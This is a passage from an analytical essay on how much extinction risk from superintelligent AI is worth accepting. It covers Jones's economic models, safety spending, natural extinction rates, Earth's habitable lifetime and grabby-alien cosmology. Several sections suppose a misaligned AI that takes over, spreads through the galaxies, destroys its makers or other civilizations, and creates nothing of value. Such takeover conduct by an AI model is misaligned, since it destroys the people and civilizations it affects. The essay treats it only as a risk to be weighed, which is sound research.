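Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, with ρ − b at −0.45 percent. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't reduce mortality, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if it does.

The threshold falls with D because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner. When later generations count for more, a few early centuries of extra wealth are a smaller share of what extinction would destroy, so the threshold approaches zero as D does.

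The rise happens because halving mortality reduces D from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the first term of U, the ceiling divided by D, 11 times as large. If ρ is zero, these figures imply a birth rate of 0.45 percent. The population would then halve about every 126 years without AI and about every 1,400 years with it. Most of the benefit behind the 91.2 percent therefore comes from AI nearly stopping a slow decline in population, a much bigger benefit than letting a fixed number of people live longer.

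Jones gives another example that avoids this problem. If the same number of people are born every year, doubling their life expectancy doubles the population in the long run. Without discounting, this increase would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

His later slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) give a threshold of 25 percent for halving mortality, even with a social discount rate of zero. Houlden explains this by separating the rate at which society discounts future generations from the rate at which people discount their own future. If people discount their own future at 1 percent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years increases the discounted length of a life from 50 years to about 67, which gives the 25 percent threshold. The acceptable risk for the same medical advance can therefore be 25, 50 or 91 percent, depending on how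 people discount their own lives and how longer lives affect population.

### The alternative to AI

In Jones's first model, the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. Houlden adds 2 percent growth outside the AI period, which makes AI less attractive because people can get richer without it. With γ close to 1, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, running it for even one year isn't worthwhile, because the extra growth would increase the value of the future by about 0.6 percent while the risk would reduce it by 1 percent.

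Houlden also considers a six-month pause in a world where AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. The pause lets researchers reduce that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause increases the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When it doesn't help, it reduces that value by around 0.4 percent.

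Jones also assumes that nothing else can drive humanity extinct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models that treat stopping technological progress as completely safe, because some dangerous technologies already exist. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction per century without AI, and a successful AI would eliminate that risk. The threshold for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth then rises from 4.9 to 15 percent. If the AI left the risk in place, the threshold would still be about 5 percent.

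Curvature also affects how dangerous the world would be without AI. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so if consumption doubled, the value of a year of life would rise from 6 years of consumption at the original level to 13 years at the doubled level. This rise leads the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to give up more consumption for safety as people get richer. In one version that fits their assumptions, the hazard is proportional to A × x², where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. If A rises 16-fold and x falls from 1 to 1/8, consumption doubles and the hazard falls to a quarter of its original level.

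High curvature therefore counts against a one-time gamble on AI, because it makes extra wealth less valuable and makes a rich society without AI more likely to become safe, which raises R. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster growth can make civilization safer in the long run. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains Aschenbrenner's early version of this idea, in which faster growth can make each year riskier but get people through the dangerous years sooner.

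A planner for the whole world might act this way. But in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of that early version, Carl Shulman objects that countries develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Getting richer doesn't remove that fear, so the hazard might stay high however little people valued another dollar of consumption.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper, which has the same title as his slides, assumes that AI will arrive and examines how much to spend on making it safer. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

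How much is worth spending depends on how well the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, a 1 percent extinction risk arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only people who are already alive. If future people equal in number to today's population also counted, the best level of spending would rise to 29.5 percent of GDP.

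Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or hard to reduce. Under Jones's approximate test, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

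Jones doesn't know the right inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. The average partly reflects the ranges he chose, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces existential risk.

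This spending reduces p and leaves p* about the same, so it could change whether AI is worth using. If γ is 2 and AI brings only 10 percent growth, a 6 percent risk is above the 4.9 percent threshold, so a ban is better than using AI. Safety spending that reduces the risk by a third, as in the baseline, would bring it to 4 percent and make using AI better than a ban.

### Small risks and extinction

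Economists can learn almost nothing about γ from people's choices about small risks, even though the threshold depends heavily on it. Suppose someone with average consumption could avoid a 1 percent chance of death by consuming less for the rest of their life. They should give up 5.8 percent of their consumption if γ is 1 and 5.7 percent if it is 2. No survey or wage study could detect such a small difference. To avoid a 50 percent chance of death, they should give up 95 percent if γ is 1 and 75 percent if it is 2, but people rarely face choices like that. Economists therefore have to estimate γ from other behaviour, such as investment decisions, and assume that the estimate also applies to lives far richer than any they have observed.

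An error in the value of a year of life matters less. Jones's 2025 paper puts consumption at $56,000 per person. Dividing $250,000 by this figure would reduce v from 6 to about 4.5, which would raise the threshold for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth only from 4.9 percent to about 6 percent.

The ceiling might also rise as new goods are invented. Houlden mentions Trammell's argument that an infinitely rich person today could live better than one a thousand years ago, because money can now buy medicines and other goods that didn't exist then. If AI invented enough new goods to double the ceiling from 7 to 14, the threshold for infinite consumption would be 54 percent instead of 7 percent. We can't infer how good those goods would be from the payments people make today.

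The same function also gives absurd results for poor people. With γ = 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the poorest countries. Taken literally, a function fitted to American choices therefore implies that many people in those countries would be better off dead. A misaligned AI would threaten them too, so a threshold for humanity can't safely be based only on what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death.

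Like Bostrom's rule, Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, although survivors could rebuild only in the second case. The two remain equivalent when future generations are counted, because births in the model depend on population, so losing a tenth of the people makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently and that this could justify lower thresholds. The model is calibrated on what people pay to protect themselves, which doesn't measure how much they care whether humanity survives.

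### Larger populations

Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. Harsimony finds this odd, since an AI that could double lifespans and make everyone infinitely rich could presumably change the birth rate too. If AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk would be 52 percent in harsimony's version of the model, compared with 30 percent in the original.

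Harsimony worries that this makes the model allow too much risk and tries making value rise more slowly than population. Using the logarithm of population gives a break-even probability of 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function gives 8 percent. The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret because the model sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. People alive now therefore contribute no value until the population grows, so the model greatly understates the loss from extinction. Fixing the value of extinction at zero makes the utility function's starting level matter, although Harsimony argues that this level is arbitrary.

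Houlden adds population growth to Jones's first model and suggests that it could come from digital minds or from settling other planets. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, people should stop the AI when v reaches g/(δ − n), where δ is the yearly risk. With 10 percent growth (g) and a 1 percent risk, population growth of 0.5 percent a year would raise the stopping point from v = 10 to v = 20. With population growth of 1 percent a year or more, people should never stop the AI, because the expected population would not fall even after allowing for extinction.

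Jones's thresholds leave out growth on a cosmic scale. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings 10 percent growth, and space settlement makes the population a thousand times larger after 200 years. Even with D still at 2 percent, the threshold rises from 4.9 to 95 percent. With a population 10¹³ times larger, as in Bostrom's biological estimate for the supercluster, the threshold would be practically 100 percent for all of Jones's values of γ.

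## The natural record: extinction rates and Earth's remaining lifetime

In Jones's model, AI is the only thing that can cause extinction, so a civilization that bans it can last forever. A real civilization would still face asteroids and volcanoes, and eventually a Sun too bright for life on Earth. The value of giving up the technology, R, therefore depends heavily on how long people could expect to survive on Earth, unless they could leave the planet without it.

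### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humans have never gone extinct, so the rate of human extinction can't be estimated from past cases, and a list of known hazards would miss any that scientists haven't discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by starting from how long humans have survived, which is at least 200,000 years. It assumes that the probability of extinction is the same every year. If that probability were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, which would have given humans a one-in-ten chance.

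AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes a simpler version of the argument from Toby Ord, who says the natural risk "couldn't really be 1 percent per century". At that rate, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries in a row would be about one in 500 million.

A longer track record gives a tighter bound:

| Starting point | Years survived | Hazard probably below | Hazard almost certainly below |
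|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row needs some caution because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo* has lost all its species except ours.

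These figures are upper bounds on the hazard, so they give lower bounds on how long people could last. The earlier examples that used 1 in 87,000 for a world without the technology therefore probably underestimated R.

The survival record is also much better at ruling out high hazards than at telling low ones apart. Humans would have had an 82 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years at an annual hazard of one in a million, and nearly 100 percent at one in a billion. Our survival is therefore barely evidence for one figure over the other, although the expected future is about a thousand times longer at the lower one if nothing else cuts it short.

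### Survivorship bias

Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long history might just mean our ancestors were lucky. If humans needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science, anyone able to date fossils would find a long human past, however dangerous the world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four models of how a species becomes able to study its own history.

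In the simplest model, a species develops science by chance, with the same probability every year. Even if this takes billions of years on average, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The bias is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science before dying out must do so unusually early. If extinction typically took 1,000 years and science typically took a million, those few species would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than our 200,000.

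In two other models, the ability becomes more likely over time or takes several steps to reach. These models produce a serious bias only if early science is almost impossible. Observers who face a hazard of 1 in 14,000 would typically have survived for 200,000 years only if the chance of developing science within 10,000 years were less than one in a trillion.

The last model assumes that science takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were exactly 200,000 years, we could infer nothing about the hazard from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because cultural change always involves some randomness. Anyone who thinks we survived against odds of 500 million to one should put the chance that science could have started early at no less than one in 500 million. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000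 years ago but spread through Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence against a rigid timetable for culture, though it doesn't show how early science could have begun.

### Other species and past disasters

Other species' histories are a less biased check, because we would be here to study the fossil record whether or not most of those species had died out. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century.

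The lifespans of our closer relatives also fit the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Our ancestors probably caused some hominin extinctions, so hominin lifespans don't reflect only natural hazards.

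Mass extinctions are much rarer than the bounds require. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, and including 13 smaller ones gives an average of about one every 30 million years.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

New Space Economy reports that Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, or one in a million a year. Nearly all of this seems to come from supervolcanoes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, his book says that a civilization-threatening supervolcano is about 100 times as likely as a comparable asteroid or comet. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the expected future at between about 330,000 and 3 million years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this error range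 is too confident.

The asteroid figures are the most reliable. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, an average risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, put the risk for the coming century at 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have tracked 95 percent of these asteroids and found none on course to hit us. An impact of that size probably wouldn't kill everyone. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide, and some scholars think a few human populations would survive even that.

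The risk from volcanoes is harder to assess. Estimates for an eruption as large as Toba, in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, though some researchers used to think it almost wiped out humanity. Smaller super-eruptions may happen every 17,000 years. If so, humans have lived through about a dozen of them, so they can't usually cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption of any kind could do so. Ord's estimate is higher than those doubts would suggest, perhaps because it also covers a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

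### Whether the record applies to modern civilization

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that we can infer little about a civilization that depends on power grids and global trade from the survival of scattered hunter-gatherers. A solar storm like the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, may happen every 100 to 500 years. For most of human history it would have harmed almost nobody, but today it could do enormous damage. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor explosion prompted a military reaction, and he worries that somebody could mistake one for a nuclear attack. Diseases also spread faster now, and one that wiped out an isolated group 100,000 years ago might have left no trace.

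For a disaster that hasn't happened in n years, Baum estimates the yearly chance at roughly 1/(3n). This gives about 2 in a million for human extinction, based on 200,000 years of survival, and about 1 in 30,000 for the collapse of civilization, which began roughly 10,000 years ago. The second figure is higher only because the record is shorter, so it reflects how little we can infer from a few thousand years without a collapse and isn't evidence that civilization is fragile.

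The effect on R depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Suppose collapses happen at a yearly rate c, and each one destroys a share w of the future's remaining expected value. R is then proportional to 1/(h + wc). With h at one in a million, c at 1 in 10,000 and w at 10 percent, R is worth about 91,000 years, compared with a million years without collapses. Baum notes that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover in most cases, while his own earlier work is less optimistic. Nobody has good evidence on w, and w could easily matter more than the chance of extinction.

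### How long Earth will stay habitable

Even a civilization that survived every disaster would eventually have to deal with the Sun, which will be about 9 percent brighter in a billion years. The effect on plants depends on how much the resulting warming speeds up the weathering of rock. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and, by weathering rock, locks it up in limestone, while volcanoes put it back. If weathering speeds up a lot, it will remove so much carbon dioxide that plants starve. If it speeds up only a little, carbon dioxide will stay high and plants will eventually overheat.

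Estimates of how long the biosphere will last have grown. In 1982, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that the photosynthetic biosphere would last another 100 million years, and ten years later Caldeira and Kasting raised this to 900 million. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that recent data favour weathering that depends only weakly on temperature. They also think plants are tougher than earlier studies assumed. One grass that grows in hot ground survives repeated exposure to 65 °C with the help of a virus-infected fungus. In their models, land plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years.

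Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, get similar figures with a three-dimensional climate model, which predicts less warming than the simpler models used in most earlier studies. They treat strong and weak weathering as two extremes and ask when plants would reach various limits.

| Weathering | Limit for plants | Billions of years from now |
|---|---|---|
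| Strong | 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide | 1.35 |
| Strong | 2.9 parts per million | 1.64 |
| Strong | 1 part per million | 1.84 |
| Weak | Average temperature of 50 °C | 1.68 |
| Weak | Average temperature of 65 °C | 1.87 |

The estimate of 1.84 billion years is tentative, since it assumes that cactus-like or underwater plants could survive with almost no carbon dioxide in the air. The oceans might also disappear first. In one climate model, a runaway greenhouse starts in about 1.1 billion years, with heat and evaporation reinforcing each other until the oceans are gone. An earlier version of Wolf's model put the start at 2.19 billion years.

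Earth's air would probably become unbreathable for people before plants died out. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated about 400,000 possible histories of Earth's air, oceans and crust over the past 600 million years. They kept the 4,787 that resembled today's Earth at the end and ran those into the future. On average, oxygen stays above 10 percent of its present level for 1.05 billion years and above 1 percent for 1.08 billion, with an uncertainty of roughly 150 million years. The two figures are close because oxygen collapses quickly once it starts to fall. People couldn't breathe at either level.

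Removing land plants from the simulations only slightly shortened the time the oxygen lasted, to 1.04 billion years, so longer-lived plants wouldn't guarantee breathable air. But Graham and colleagues list this study among those that assume fairly strong weathering, and weaker weathering might delay the loss of oxygen. Heat would then become the problem. If carbon dioxide stayed at today's level, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations give an average temperature of 36 °C in 1.5 billion years, over 20 degrees warmer than now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20 degrees of warming would make most of the planet uninhabitable for humans.

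A billion years is therefore a reasonable ceiling if people do nothing about the Sun. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, reflective particles in the stratosphere and moving Earth to a wider orbit. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't rule out any of these.

### Combining the hazard with the ceiling

With no limit on Earth's habitability, civilization would last 1/h years on average. If Earth stays habitable for only T years, that falls to

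(1 − e^(−hT))/h.

The last column below gives the break-even probability for a technology that would remove every hazard until T but would not improve life or help anyone leave Earth. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, and it does not discount the future.

| Yearly hazard without the technology | Expected years if T is 1 billion | Expected years if T is 1.86 billion | p* if T is 1 billion |
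|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 | 87,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 632 million | 844 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 952 million | 1.7 billion | 5% |

At a hazard of one in a million, the ceiling hardly matters, because civilization would almost certainly be gone long before Earth became uninhabitable. The ceiling starts to matter only when the hazard is around one in a billion. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth assumes a population that lasts for a billion years, so it holds only if the hazard is at least that low. At one in a million, the expected number of lives is about 10¹³. The smaller number makes no practical difference if success means settling the cosmos, since the threshold only moves from 1 − 10⁻³⁶ to 1 − 10⁻³⁹.

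Keeping the risk of human extinction to one in a billion a year would be an extraordinary achievement. If mass extinctions come every 30 million years, people would have to survive about 97 percent of them, even if nothing else threatened humanity. They might manage this with asteroid defences, food stores and shelters, none of which obviously requires superintelligence.

As in the earlier examples with uncertain hazards, even a small chance of becoming that safe has a large effect on R. Suppose people without the technology have a 1 percent chance of reducing the hazard to one in a billion, and otherwise it stays at one in a million. The expected future is then about 7.3 million years, of which 6.3 million come from the 1 percent chance. The billion-year ceiling does matter in this case, because without it the 1 percent chance would add 10 million years.

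### War, engineered disease and permanent control

Durations based on natural hazards leave out dangers that people create. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was still more than four times their loosest bound on the natural risk. On the same assumption, keeping the extinction risk from nuclear war to one in a billion a year would require such wars to happen no more than once in a million years.

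Engineered disease could shorten the future even more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from it over the coming century, although other researchers consider extinction from this cause extremely unlikely. If that risk continued every century, civilization would last only about 3,000 years on average, however safe it was from asteroids. Giving up superintelligence wouldn't remove this danger. That might take further bans, like the halt on research towards "mirror bacteria" that a group of biologists called for in 2024. These synthetic microbes might be able to evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

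Enforcing such bans might require keeping the world permanently under control, and no one has observed such a world either. A world authority could prevent wars and inspect laboratories, but a single bad decision by its leaders could endanger everyone at once. Baum's rule can't give a rough figure for this risk, because n is zero. Control might also make life worse while it lasted. If a permanent ban reduced the hazard to one in a billion but halved the value of every year, the threshold in the table would be 68 percent instead of 37.

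## Cosmological models and other civilizations

The thresholds close to 100 percent arise because even a billion safe years on Earth would be worth almost nothing compared with a settled universe. This comparison assumes that galaxies stay empty if people don't settle them, but other civilizations might settle them instead. If so, giving up a technology preserves whatever good those civilizations would do there, and R has to include that good.

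### Adding other civilizations to the formula

We count only the resources that people's descendants would take after a success, and set S = 1. Let A be the value that others would create with those resources if people did not take them. (Earlier, A stood for the average value of an AI's universe, which is unrelated.) If a civilization confined to Earth is worth r, then R = r + A. What others do elsewhere is the same in every case, unless somebody attacks them, so it does not affect the break-even probability p*.

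Suppose that A is 0.5 and r is close to zero. If the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills all humans, other civilizations still arrive, so M is also 0.5. Then p* = (0.5 − r)/0.5, which is almost 100 percent. Extinction and relinquishment leave the same galaxies to the same civilizations, so the only extra loss from extinction is the small value r.

A misaligned AI could reach the galaxies before other civilizations did. If it then made nothing of value, M would be 0 and p* would be 50 percent. The AI could lower the threshold this much just by keeping others out, without causing any suffering. If it also destroyed existing civilizations worth 0.5, M would be −0.5 and p* would be 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent.

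| A | p* if catastrophe is only human extinction | p* if a worthless AI takes the others' share | p* if it also destroys civilizations worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 10% | 7% |

If a share f of catastrophes are takeovers and the rest are simple extinctions, M = (1 − f)A. With A = 0.5, the threshold is 1/(1 + f), the same as in the earlier example where the galaxies would otherwise stay empty and an AI's universe was as bad as success was good.

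### How expansion models work

The size of A depends partly on how much space other civilizations would take. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, describes civilizations that want to expand, appear at random places and spread in every direction at a steady speed. Olson compares this process to a phase transition, in which bubbles appear at random and grow until they meet.

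The share of the universe that expanding civilizations have filled by some date depends on N, the expected number of them that could have reached a given galaxy by then. The chance that none has arrived is e^(−N), which is also the share of the universe still unoccupied. That share is 37 percent when N is 1 and below 1 percent when N is 5. N depends mainly on how fast these civilizations expand and how often new ones appear.

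Very few civilizations would be needed to fill the universe with self-spreading machines. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates the conditions under which such machines would have filled half of it by today. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough.

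*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how common expanding civilizations are. It defines a civilization as "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there. The model takes three numbers as inputs.

One parameter, n, is the number of very unlikely steps evolution must get through to produce a civilization. The chance of finishing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use the timing of events in Earth's history to choose a middle value of 6 for n, so doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. To set the overall rate, they treat today as a typical date for a grabby civilization to appear, which they think is reasonable whether or not humans ever become one.

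Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because astronomers see no altered regions in the sky. If these civilizations expanded slowly, we would probably see some of them, and they would look enormous. A civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers see it before it arrives.

On these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, well under 1 percent of the roughly 20 billion that humanity could affect. Together they would eventually fill all of space, so if humanity never expanded, other civilizations would take almost everything it left unclaimed.

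The speed estimate fails if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty-looking sky is evidence against civilizations that harvest whole galaxies but doesn't rule out machines that are harder to detect. Hanson and colleagues accept that civilizations could be expanding more slowly if the changes they make are too subtle for us to notice.

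### Whether anyone else is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of any sign of other civilizations is not puzzling. People often estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying their best guesses for factors such as the number of planets and the chance that life begins on one. But the average number can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none. Suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets, and the chance of a civilization on each is equally likely to be 1 in 10¹⁰ or 1 in 10³⁰. The average number of civilizations is then five billion, but there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone.

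Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use the full range of estimates in the literature and find a large probability of little or no alien life. They give a 38 percent chance that nobody else is now in the observable universe, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. We haven't seen anyone, which makes this more likely still.

We can infer less from our own existence than it might seem, because people would find themselves on an inhabited planet however rare such planets were. Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some chosen class of them. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours universes with more observers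 in our position, and therefore universes where civilizations are common.

The estimated chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends heavily on the choice between self-indication and self-sampling. The Center on Long-Term Risk ran its model with three starting estimates of how hard it is for civilizations to evolve. Under self-indication, the chance was less than 0.1 percent for all three. Under self-sampling among observers in civilizations that have not yet expanded, it was between 64 and 92 percent.

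Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling with the same class of observers, yet they conclude that aliens exist. Their main evidence is that humans seem to have arrived early. Red dwarf stars can shine for up to 20 trillion years, so if advanced life can evolve around them, most of it should appear long after today. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date because they would fill the universe and leave no room for later arrivals. But if advanced life can't evolve around red dwarfs, humans aren't especially early and their date needs little explanation.

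Center on Long-Term Risk finds that self-sampling strongly favours this second explanation unless we are already confident that planets around long-lived stars are habitable. Astronomers may eventually be able to settle whether they are. Other researchers have also forcefully challenged the unlikely steps in the model, which is partly why Kipping left them out. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) acknowledges that Olson's own models don't require any expanding civilizations to exist.

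All of these estimates use humanity as their only example of a civilization. One example isn't enough to tell whether civilizations appear on one planet in a million or one in 10³⁰, so the estimates depend mostly on assumptions about how to reason from it.

### How much space others would take

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) estimates what would happen to the space people left unused. He starts with a very wide range of possibilities for how common life is and rules out frequencies so high that another civilization would almost certainly have reached us by now. He then applies the self-indication assumption and simulates civilizations that spread at 80 percent of the speed of light.

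On average, probes from Earth reach about 5 percent of the reachable universe before anyone else. If people never sent any, others would eventually settle about 64 percent of the space those probes would have reached first, and the remaining 36 percent would stay empty. Under different assumptions, the 64 percent figure ranges from roughly 50 to 80 percent. Some space stays empty because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. A civilization that set out ten billion years from now could reach only 15 percent of the volume that we can.

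The 5 percent is an average over very different possibilities. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and a civilization from Earth gets about 0.1 percent of the region that light from Earth could ever reach. In another example, only 150 appear, and the one from Earth gets 31 percent. Even the smaller share contains at least 100,000 galaxies, far more than one star system.

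Under Finnveden's figures, A is 0.64 times the value of alien settlement relative to ours. If the two are equally valuable, the threshold for a takeover by a worthless AI is 36 percent. The example with A = 0.5 describes aliens who produce about 78 percent as much value from each galaxy as people would. A would be slightly lower if the aliens arrived later than people would have. If they arrived a billion years later and the galaxies stayed useful for ten billion years, A would fall by a tenth.

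An average over whether aliens exist has to account for the larger gain in an empty universe, where success would bring people all the reachable galaxies instead of 5 percent of them. The table combines that possibility with Finnveden's averages. It assumes that value is proportional to resources, that alien settlement is as good as ours, and that every catastrophe is a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value.

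| Chance that nobody else would settle the reachable universe | p* |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 85% | 99% |

Someone who accepts self-indication should therefore be near the top of the table, while someone who accepts self-sampling could easily be near the bottom. I don't know of any observation that could settle which is right. Someone unsure should lean towards the high thresholds, since a 10 percent chance of an empty universe is enough to raise the threshold from 36 to 80 percent.

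Self-indication also favours universes where few civilizations expand, because expansion prevents later observers like us. In Center on Long-Term Risk's example with 7,000 grabby civilizations, only about 2.5 percent of civilizations like ours become grabby. If human successes and AI takeovers were equally unlikely to lead to settlement, the threshold for A = 0.5 would still be 50 percent. But if a success had only a 2.5 percent chance of leading to settlement and a misaligned AI always spread, the threshold would drop to about 2 percent.

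Another approach keeps the probabilities unchanged and treats your decision as one that every civilization in your position makes with you. Total utilitarians who reason this way should act as if other civilizations almost certainly exist, as they would under self-indication. A commenter on Finnveden's post adds that they should also count civilizations that reason like us but evolved in quite different conditions. This could make relinquishment less attractive, because some of the neighbours who would have taken the space would relinquish too. If half of them did, A would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the threshold for a takeover would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

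### Whether others would use the space better

Finnveden argues that if no single set of values is correct, humans are more likely than aliens to share your values, which is a reason to expect alien settlement to be worse by your standards. But he leaves the comparison open, because intelligent species might come to similar conclusions about what is good.

AIs built by aliens, rather than the aliens themselves, may take some of the space. Olson lists an accidental AI catastrophe among the possible causes of rapid expansion, and the Center on Long-Term Risk includes among grabby civilizations a misaligned AI that destroys its makers and then spreads. A is therefore an average over alien successes and alien catastrophes.

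Suppose that alien successes are as good as ours, that misaligned AIs are worthless wherever they come from, and that others would take 64 percent of the space. If a share m of the others are misaligned AIs, then A = 0.64(1 − m). The threshold for a takeover is 36 percent if m is zero, 49 percent if m is 20 percent and 68 percent if m is 50 percent.

If other civilizations' risk m equals our own risk p, giving up the technology never helps. Using it is worth 1 − p, while leaving the space to others is worth only 0.64(1 − p), because they take the same risk and would settle fewer galaxies. A ban that eventually fails has a similar effect, since somebody else takes the risk later. Leaving the galaxies to others is a good reason for restraint only if they are likely to be considerably safer than we are.

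I doubt we can count on this. Olson points out that civilizations that abandon powerful but dangerous technology can't expand in the way he describes, so they end up with an insignificant part of the universe. The neighbours who took our share would therefore not include the most cautious civilizations. They might still include many that waited until the technology was safe, and those would lose little by waiting a million years. Nobody has any evidence on how common such civilizations are.

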